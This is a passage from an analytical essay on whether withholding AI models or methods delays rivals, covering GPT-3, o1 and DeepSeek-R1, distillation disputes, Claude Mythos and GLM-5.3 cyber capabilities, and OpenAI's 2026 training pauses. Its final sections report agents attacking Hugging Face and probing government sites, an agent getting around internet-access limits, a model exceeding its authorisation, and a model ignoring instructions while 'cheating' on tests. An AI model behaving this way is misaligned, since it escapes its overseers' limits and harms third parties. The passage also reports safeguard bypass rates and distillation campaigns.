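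It is harder to say whether Anthropic's restraint delayed the race. If Anthropic had launched a popular chatbot in the middle of 2022, the boom that followed ChatGPT might have begun a few months sooner. Its restraint could not have delayed the boom for longer, because OpenAI was free to launch its own product. Some outsiders suspect that the restraint backfired. One participant in an online discussion gave a probability of about 30% that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This is speculation, but it illustrates how a rumour about an unreleased model could set off the competition its developer hoped to avoid.

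Anthropic's launch of Claude in March 2023 worried some people too. Six days earlier, the company had published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which argued that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within the decade. In the discussion under *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, an otherwise sympathetic reader disagreed mainly about how likely the company's strategy was to speed up the race and how bad that would be.

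ChatGPT affected competitors' releases much sooner than it affected their capabilities. Google already had a conversational model called LaMDA, which it had described publicly but not released. A former Google engineer told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason for holding it back. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. Google had had the capability for more than a year, and decided to let people use it because of ChatGPT's success.

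OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the next big advance, in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not make GPT-4 arrive sooner. Any effect on emergence dates had to come later, through investment. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest billions more dollars in OpenAI, and its rivals increased their own spending. That money paid for chips and staff that could make later models arrive sooner, but how much sooner depends on what investors would have done without ChatGPT.

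### Did the publicity speed up the field?

Some researchers who worried about AI risk thought the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous than the model. Anyone who read the paper could see that a language model became far more capable when its developers simply used more data and computing power. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and open-source tools.

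OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity for GPT-3 by writing the paper in a restrained style and discussing the model's weaknesses. The API let OpenAI control misuse, but it also brought publicity. Interest surged only after people with access began posting examples on Twitter.

The publicity could also have made later models cheaper to train, through what the newcomers discovered. In March 2022 DeepMind published the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text that Gundlach and colleagues later studied. Cottier calculates that the rule cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. If GPT-3 led DeepMind to work harder on language models, it indirectly made the next generation cheaper for everyone, including OpenAI.

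The usual reply, which has some merit, is that computing power was growing anyway and someone would soon have trained a model this large. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion early in 2020. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that several groups were building bigger models every few months, although it wasn't obvious to everyone that size was the main reason the models kept improving.

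Cottier tested the reply by asking when people would have expected a model that used as much computing power as GPT-3. He concluded that it came 11 months early, with a 90% range of five to 17 months. That figure is a weighted average of three very different estimates. The trend for typical models reached GPT-3's level 25 months after its publication. Leading models often use about ten times as much computing power as typical ones, and when he allowed for this, the gap shrank to two months. The researcher's remarks suggested about 12 months. GPT-3 was never meant to be a typical model, so the 25-month estimate is surely too high. Without it, the weighted average would be about five months.

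But the trend in computing power results from companies' spending decisions, which depend on what the companies believe. Google could have afforded a $12 million training run well before 2020 but chose not to pay for one until it saw GPT-3's results. When the leading training runs were this cheap for a large company, a single impressive result could move the date a capability appeared by months just by drawing attention. Once training runs cost far more, publicity also has to attract investors, and companies have to turn the money into chips and data centres, so publicity takes longer to affect when a capability appears.

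Cottier's study suggests that a developer acting alone can do most to slow others by hiding even the existence of a model. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, during which Naver, AI21 Labs, Inspur, Baidu, and Microsoft with Nvidia all trained models of roughly GPT-3's scale or larger. They didn't need to know about Gopher because OpenAI had already shown that models of that scale were possible.

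## AlphaFold and o1, whose methods were kept back

OpenAI published a paper on how it had built GPT-3, so the companies that followed had a method as well as an example. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and o1 is a language model that reasons before it answers. Their developers showed what the systems could do but at first held back most of the method. These cases come closer to testing how much it helps other developers to know only that something can be done.

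### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, research groups in the CASP contest are given the sequences of proteins and predict their shapes, which laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the fourteenth contest, CASP14, by a wide margin. Predictions score from 0 to 100, depending on how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. The review *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins* gives AlphaFold 2's average score as 85.1, compared with a maximum of 65.7 in the previous contest.

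The organisers announced the results on 30 November 2020, and DeepMind outlined the program at the contest's conference. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features they learned about there. AlphaFold 2 started from the raw sequences of related proteins, whereas earlier programs had started from statistics about those sequences. It used attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, to relate distant parts of the chain. It passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of the distances between amino acids, and then adjusted the positions of atoms directly. DeepMind had trained all of these stages together, using errors in the finished structure to correct every earlier step.

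Baek worked in David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second in the contest with an older kind of program. The talk didn't explain how to fit the five features together, so the group tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. Their first successful network had one track for sequences and another for distances. They then added a third track for positions in three-dimensional space, which ran alongside the other two. As they understood it, AlphaFold 2 worked on positions only after it had finished with sequences and distances. The finished program, RoseTTAFold, was therefore partly a reconstruction and partly a new design.

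RoseTTAFold clearly beat the group's own second-placed entry on the contest's proteins, but AlphaFold 2 was still more accurate. Baek and colleagues suspected that hardware explained part of the gap. They lacked the memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had reported running several graphics processors for days on a single prediction. RoseTTAFold needed about an hour and a half of database searches and then ten minutes on one gaming card for a protein of under 400 amino acids. It also helped to solve four structures from X-ray data on which earlier methods had failed.

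DeepMind and Baker's group both published on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the contest results. DeepMind had submitted its paper in May, before Baker's group posted a draft of theirs in June, so the rival program can't have prompted the submission. DeepMind had made its contest predictions between May and August 2020, and Baker's group had its program, RoseTTAFold, running in a continuous public test by 15 May 2021. Baker's group was therefore nine months to a year behind, with a less accurate program, even though the two papers came out on the same day.

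The group also had much more to go on than proof that the result was possible, since its experiments started from the five features in the talk. A group that had heard only the score would probably have taken longer, though it might still have guessed some of the features, because the use of attention was already spreading through the rest of AI.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind published its method in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, with a detailed description of the network, but withheld the code and weights. Outsiders could use the program only through a website that limited the number of predictions per day and did not let them test new drug molecules. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the program to design drugs, which gave DeepMind a commercial reason for the restrictions. More than a thousand scientists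 signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

Other developers had built their own versions by then or soon afterwards.

| Program | Developer | Date | Time since the AlphaFold 3 paper | Accuracy its developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | Late August 2024 | Under 4 months | Comparable for common molecule types |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 9 September 2024 | 4 months | 77% on a drug-binding test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
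| Boltz-1 | MIT researchers | 17 November 2024 | 6 months | Comparable on a range of tests |

The drug-binding test counts a prediction as correct if it places a drug-like molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its true position. The first two programs were already available when DeepMind released its own code on 11 November, for non-commercial use only.

The developers chose the tests in these comparisons, so "comparable" may overstate the results. But four months is not much longer than it takes to write and train such a program, and the training data was mostly public. Withholding code and weights therefore delayed capable rivals very little once they had the paper.

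### What OpenAI showed and hid

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI also published two graphs, one for compute used in training and one for compute used in answering, in which accuracy rose steadily each time the compute was multiplied.

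On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the first attempt. The early version of o1 that OpenAI released that day, o1-preview, solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which was not yet available, solved 74.4%.

OpenAI did not disclose how it rewarded o1's reasoning, which problems it trained on or how much compute it used. It also hid the reasoning text from users and showed them a model-written summary, although the announcement included a few complete examples. Its stated reasons for hiding the text included competitive advantage, user experience and the chance to monitor the model's thinking. OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning unaltered for monitoring, and didn't want users to see what the model might then write.

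People outside OpenAI had to guess how o1 worked, and *o1 a technical primer* explored four hypotheses. Popular guesses included tree search, in which a program explores many branches of reasoning before choosing one, and a second model that grades every step. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tried both and gave them up. OpenAI's secrecy probably made its rivals lose a little time on wrong guesses like these.

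### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both released models comparable to o1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1 was announced. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built two of them. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter language model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

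For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program checked each final answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the model's code on test cases. It also gave credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, but did not judge the reasoning. DeepSeek then scored each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

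If four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive scores and less likely to write answers like the others. The model learns nothing about correctness from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all the answers in the group score the same.

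DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became much longer, and words associated with checking and doubt, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. Nobody had taught it to check its work. It presumably learned to because answers that included checks were right more often.

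R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them clearly, and trained the base model to imitate them. It then ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next, DeepSeek trained on a mix of good answers from the resulting model and examples of writing and other everyday tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

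Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 in a similar way. It first trained the model on a small set of long worked solutions, then rewarded it for correct answers while letting it write up to 128,000 tokens. To save computation, Moonshot let the model continue unfinished answers from earlier rounds instead of starting again. It also penalised needlessly long answers. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used neither tree search nor a model that grades each step.

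| Test | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % solved | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| MATH-500, % solved | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 96.6 | 96.3 | 94 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. On other tests, o1 kept a lead, scoring 75.7% to R1's 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 47% to R1's 30% on a test of obscure facts. Old exam problems can leak into training data, so the 2025 AIME, which students sat after R1's release, was a fairer test. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%. DeepSeek had evidently caught up in mathematical reasoning but not in every area.

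### Were they independent?

DeepSeek was already working in this direction. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it had published its method of scoring each answer against a group of answers as a way to train models in mathematics. On 20 November, less than ten weeks after o1-preview came out, it released a preview of R1 that it said performed about as well on AIME. It could hardly have built all of that from nothing in ten weeks. OpenAI's announcement added evidence that the approach kept improving with more compute, which is a good reason to spend more on it.

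Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024. All of these developers had seen OpenAI's announcement, so their releases were not independent discoveries and don't show that someone would soon have built such a model without OpenAI.

The four-month gap also understates OpenAI's lead. In November 2023, news reports described Q*, an OpenAI project that seems to have been a forerunner of o1. If OpenAI had a working version of the method by then, it was about a year ahead of DeepSeek, and its rivals spent most of that year without proof that the method could work.

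Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because the web pages used to train it contained many answers those models had written. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of training. The base model's training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so it could not have learned o1's way of reasoning from this text. Text from GPT-4 could still have made the base model better at mathematics and reinforcement learning easier.

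Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley got similar results on a small scale. For about $30, they used reinforcement learning to teach a model with three billion parameters to check its work in a number game. They started from one of Alibaba's models, which may also have learned from OpenAI's text. Even so, the result makes it more believable that DeepSeek's recipe works as described and that R1 did not need secret help from o1.

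### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but a rival can also use it to copy a model without knowing how its developer built it. After R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly taken data from their systems, according to the newsletter article *The Zero-Day Monster*. In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of trying to free-ride on American laboratories.

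Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied that R1's success depended on copying, in documents released with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek has an interest in saying so, but its account fits what is publicly known. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so anyone who wanted to train a model on the full text would have needed a way to extract it.

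Anthropic made much more specific accusations a year later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) described this as an alleged breach of corporate law, but Anthropic's post refers to its own terms of service and regional restrictions.

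MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic matched the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce the kind of training data OpenAI had tried to protect. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

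These accusations don't settle how DeepSeek made R1. Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and does not mention R1 or k1.5. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a month after R1 and k1.5 came out, so Claude had no long reasoning of this kind for DeepSeek and Moonshot to copy when they trained those models. DeepSeek's denial covers only R1 and came months before Anthropic's post, so it doesn't address the newer accusation.

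Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and it argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. It writes that this progress depends "in significant part" on American models but does not measure how much. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of that dependence, because a few well-chosen examples can be more useful than millions of ordinary ones.

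DeepSeek's own experiments show that a developer with a small model can gain much more from a strong model's outputs than from knowing how the strong model was trained. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and trained one version with the kind of reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first version solved 47% of the 2024 AIME problems and the second solved 72.6%. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to hide o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek published R1's, along with the weights, so anyone could train on that reasoning.

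### Why copying and rediscovery differ

If rivals rediscovered the method, hiding it delayed them by only a few months once the world had seen the result. To gain more time, OpenAI would have had to hide o1's existence, as GCHQ hid public-key cryptography. If rivals instead trained their models on o1's outputs, OpenAI could have protected its lead by restricting who used the model, even if everyone knew about it, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query.

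The two explanations also lead to different estimates of the counterfactual delay. A developer that rediscovers a method was probably already close to it, so without the leader it would lose only encouragement and any hints it picked up. A developer that copies would have to do the leader's work itself, and the gap between the two developers is almost no guide to how long that would take. A copy might follow the original by weeks even if the copier would have needed years alone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

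Copying alone also can't make a new capability emerge, because somebody must have built the original. It mainly makes diffusion happen sooner, especially if the copier publishes its weights. A copier could still affect when later capabilities emerge if it used the time saved to overtake the leader, or if the leader spent more on research to stay ahead.

The evidence suggests that the developers of R1 and k1.5 more likely rediscovered the reasoning method, with a strong hint, than copied it. Copying may explain more of Chinese developers' later progress in programming and software tool use, the abilities that Moonshot and MiniMax targeted in Claude.

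The hint was so valuable partly because DeepSeek already had a strong base model. A developer without one could have done very little with the same announcement. Most companies that followed GPT-3 had to pay for a new, very large training run. DeepSeek estimated that R1's additional training cost $294,000 at rental prices, and it took less than two weeks on 512 chips. The final training run for the base model had cost about $5.6 million, but DeepSeek needed that model anyway. Without o1, DeepSeek would probably have tried large-scale reinforcement learning on its new base model within a year, since it already had the scoring method and problems with checkable answers.

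## Claude Mythos Preview and the training pauses of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Mythos could find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take over a computer or read its data. Anthropic let a limited group of organisations use the model to repair important software before attackers had a similar one. Outside testers soon confirmed that Mythos could do much of what worried Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 had been mostly hypothetical.

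The capability emerged some weeks before the announcement. *Claude Mythos #2*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had already used Mythos to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. News of the model leaked in March. On 2 April, an outside commentator worked out that Anthropic had an unannounced system checking open-source software for flaws. Flyorov had similarly inferred in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb, but Anthropic's secret lasted only weeks.

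Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The launch partners were large companies, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in cash donations, and promised a progress report after 90 days.

Anthropic said that the model's hacking skill came from general improvement, not from training in security. If so, withholding Mythos could do little to slow other developers. GCHQ's secret was a particular idea that outsiders had to think of for themselves. A developer whose models get better at hacking as they get better at programming doesn't need such an idea, and would reach the same capability by continuing with its existing plans.

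### How quickly others followed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An early version of Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The version that Anthropic gave its partners completed it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

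OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was the second model to complete the 32 steps, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so AISI concluded only that Mythos can exploit systems with weak security. AISI thought other models with the same abilities would probably follow.

A model like GPT-5.5 takes months to develop, so OpenAI can hardly have built it in response to Mythos. The two companies reached roughly the same level within weeks of each other, which suggests that without Anthropic, that level would have arrived only slightly later. But the version of Mythos that partners used was clearly better than GPT-5.5, and other developers took longer to match it.

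The research organisation Epoch AI tried to measure the difference in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests), most of them about writing exploits, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. The partners' version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The early version of Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some people who compared those two thought Anthropic had exaggerated.

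At the usual pace of improvement after GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have needed about four months to match the stronger Mythos, and it may have been slightly quicker. The Decoder reported that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Mythos 5, Anthropic's modestly better successor to Mythos Preview, on the 32-step network.

The best guess is that, without Anthropic, this level of skill would have emerged three or four months later. Epoch AI's intervals allow anything from no delay to a delay of about a year. OpenAI also knew about Mythos while it was working on GPT-5.6 Sol, and might have put less effort into cyber skills without that knowledge.

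The rest of the field was also advancing quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both April models exceeded that trend. Nobody could yet tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

### GLM-5.3

People without access to Mythos had to wait longer for an open-weight model with similar abilities. On 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

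Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos in 56 (14%). This difference is small enough to be due to chance. On a private Anthropic benchmark of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos on 6%, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware).

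Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models comparable to Mythos "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous because it sells closed ones. Its scores are still fairly believable, because Anthropic was admitting that a rival had nearly caught up with its most closely guarded product, and a US government assessment broadly agreed.

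Z.ai's account of how its model gained cyber capability resembles Anthropic's. *GLM-5.3*, the company's page for the model, explains that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June. Every gain came from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded this training. Like DeepSeek with R1, Z.ai could reach a new capability within a few months because it already had a strong base model.

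Anthropic's announcement in April may have encouraged Z.ai by showing what a model could do. Z.ai would have had difficulty distilling Mythos Preview directly, because only Anthropic's partners could use it.

Z.ai also had more effect on when the capability spread than the small gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos suggests. Two other leading open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved none of the tasks on Anthropic's private benchmark. If Z.ai had kept its weights private, the public would have had to wait for one of those developers or somebody else to improve. We can't tell from a score of zero how long that would have taken. But a single developer can make a capability spread sooner by publishing its model, while withholding the model delays the spread only until another developer publishes something similar.

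GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models on several tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, which give GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 78.0%. These percentages are much higher than Anthropic's, probably because they include credit for partial progress towards an exploit. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, a larger collection of real flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Two models can therefore complete about the same number of the hardest exploits while one does much better on the rest, although Mythos 5 is also slightly stronger than the model Anthropic used in its comparison.

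The security company Irregular tested longer attacks, in which a model must carry out many dependent steps across a simulated network. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed model that completed 12 of 12.

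Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been as much as eight months behind the first closed models to show this kind of ability on long attacks.

Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws may come from memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs. Code that the model recalled from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed, which an attacker looking for a new flaw can't do. In another test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code after Irregular told it not to.

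Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so the problem affects both sides of the comparison. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 for Anthropic also found previously unreported flaws, which the model can't have memorised. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had claimed about the same improvement.

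### Why estimates of the lag differ

In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier on cyber benchmarks. In July, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, also a four-month gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI has estimated a gap of six to seven months in cyber skills.

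Most of AISI's range comes from differences between its two kinds of test.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months |

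The short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, and models had five attempts at each. On the network, a model must also carry a plan through many steps, and one step it can't manage may end the attack. AISI trusts the network results less because it has only a few such simulations and can't always tell whether a model stopped for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. Its headline range of 4 to 7 months also somewhat understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags, since that model did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released.

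The gap between open and closed models also depends on whether it is measured backward from the open model or forward from the closed one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of many benchmarks, separates the two measures. In July 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed models from about February, a backward-looking gap of around four months. The forward-looking gap, the time until an open model would match the closed frontier of July, was still unknown. AISI warned that its results could not predict when an open model would repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In Anthropic's exploit tests, that took an open model a little under five months.

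According to the same analysis, counting from the first model that passes a threshold introduces a bias. Scores vary by chance, and the first model to pass is more likely than most to have been lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models have more chances to pass early by luck, which makes the gap look longer than it is. AISI's tests may also exaggerate the gap because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

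Some lower figures aren't about hacking. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. A developer can be nearer the frontier in programming or mathematics than in long cyberattacks, so a general index is a poor guide to its lag in one dangerous skill.

All these estimates also use release dates, but Anthropic had been using Mythos for weeks before announcing it. The gap between the dates when the capability emerged could be longer or shorter than the gap between releases, depending on how long each company had its model before releasing it.

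The lag behind the frontier may matter less to an attacker than which models are available. CAISI's comparison included American models that only vetted customers could use. With GLM-5.3, people who could not pass the vetting went from having no such model to having one they could modify freely. They still needed powerful computers, because GLM-5.3 is too large for ordinary machines.

### What Glasswing gave defenders

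About 20 weeks passed between the start of Project Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and argue that this gave defenders a head start. The Decoder quotes Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of the model's dangers, as saying that partners sometimes found twice as many serious flaws in a few weeks as they normally find in a year.

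Public records fit these claims. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more flaws rated high or critical in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models, including Mythos and some from OpenAI, had done a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though Mythos found no new kinds of flaw.

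It is harder to say how much of this required Mythos. The partners had gained up to $100 million of free computing to look for flaws, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE claims that even small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. But recognising a flaw in a passage already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Thezvi challenged sceptics to find new flaws of the same quality with older models, at a similar cost and speed.

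The best comparison comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools before they tried Mythos, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Few other projects had been through the same checks beforehand, and if more had, Mythos might have added equally little there.

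XBOW, a security-testing company, found that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. It also thought that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well as using Mythos or better, and cost less. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly helped by raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws were serious. That can still save a lot of work, because people have to check each report before they fix anything.

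Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's owners fix it and users install the fix. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. The work took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and cost $20.40. Users who are slow to install fixes are therefore in more danger once such a model is public, even if Glasswing's partners found the flaw months earlier. A count of 10,000 discoveries doesn't measure how many of those users were protected in time.

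The restriction also excluded many defenders. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic was blocking access for China and apparently for the European Union. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws it had identified in 269 open-source projects. An open-weight model is available to defenders and attackers alike, but defenders benefit only if they have the staff and time to use it.

Anthropic could instead have sold Mythos to everyone with safeguards that block dangerous requests, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI notes that no cyber catastrophe followed that launch. If Claude's safeguards had been as strong in April as they were in Anthropic's September tests, a public release might have helped many more defenders without helping attackers much. But Anthropic was still improving its safeguards in April and could not have known how well they would work. The restriction probably gave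 defenders some useful weeks or months, but less than the full 20 weeks.

### The pauses of August and September

Restricting who can use a model doesn't prevent harm the model does during its developer's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, and OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training. Stopping training, unlike withholding a finished model, can delay when the next capability appears.

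OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September, less than a week after restarting that run, it began giving selected customers access to GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it had classed as having "critical" cyber capability.

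A second, broader pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

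OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). As with Mythos, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed its diffusion but did not change its emergence date, because the model already existed.

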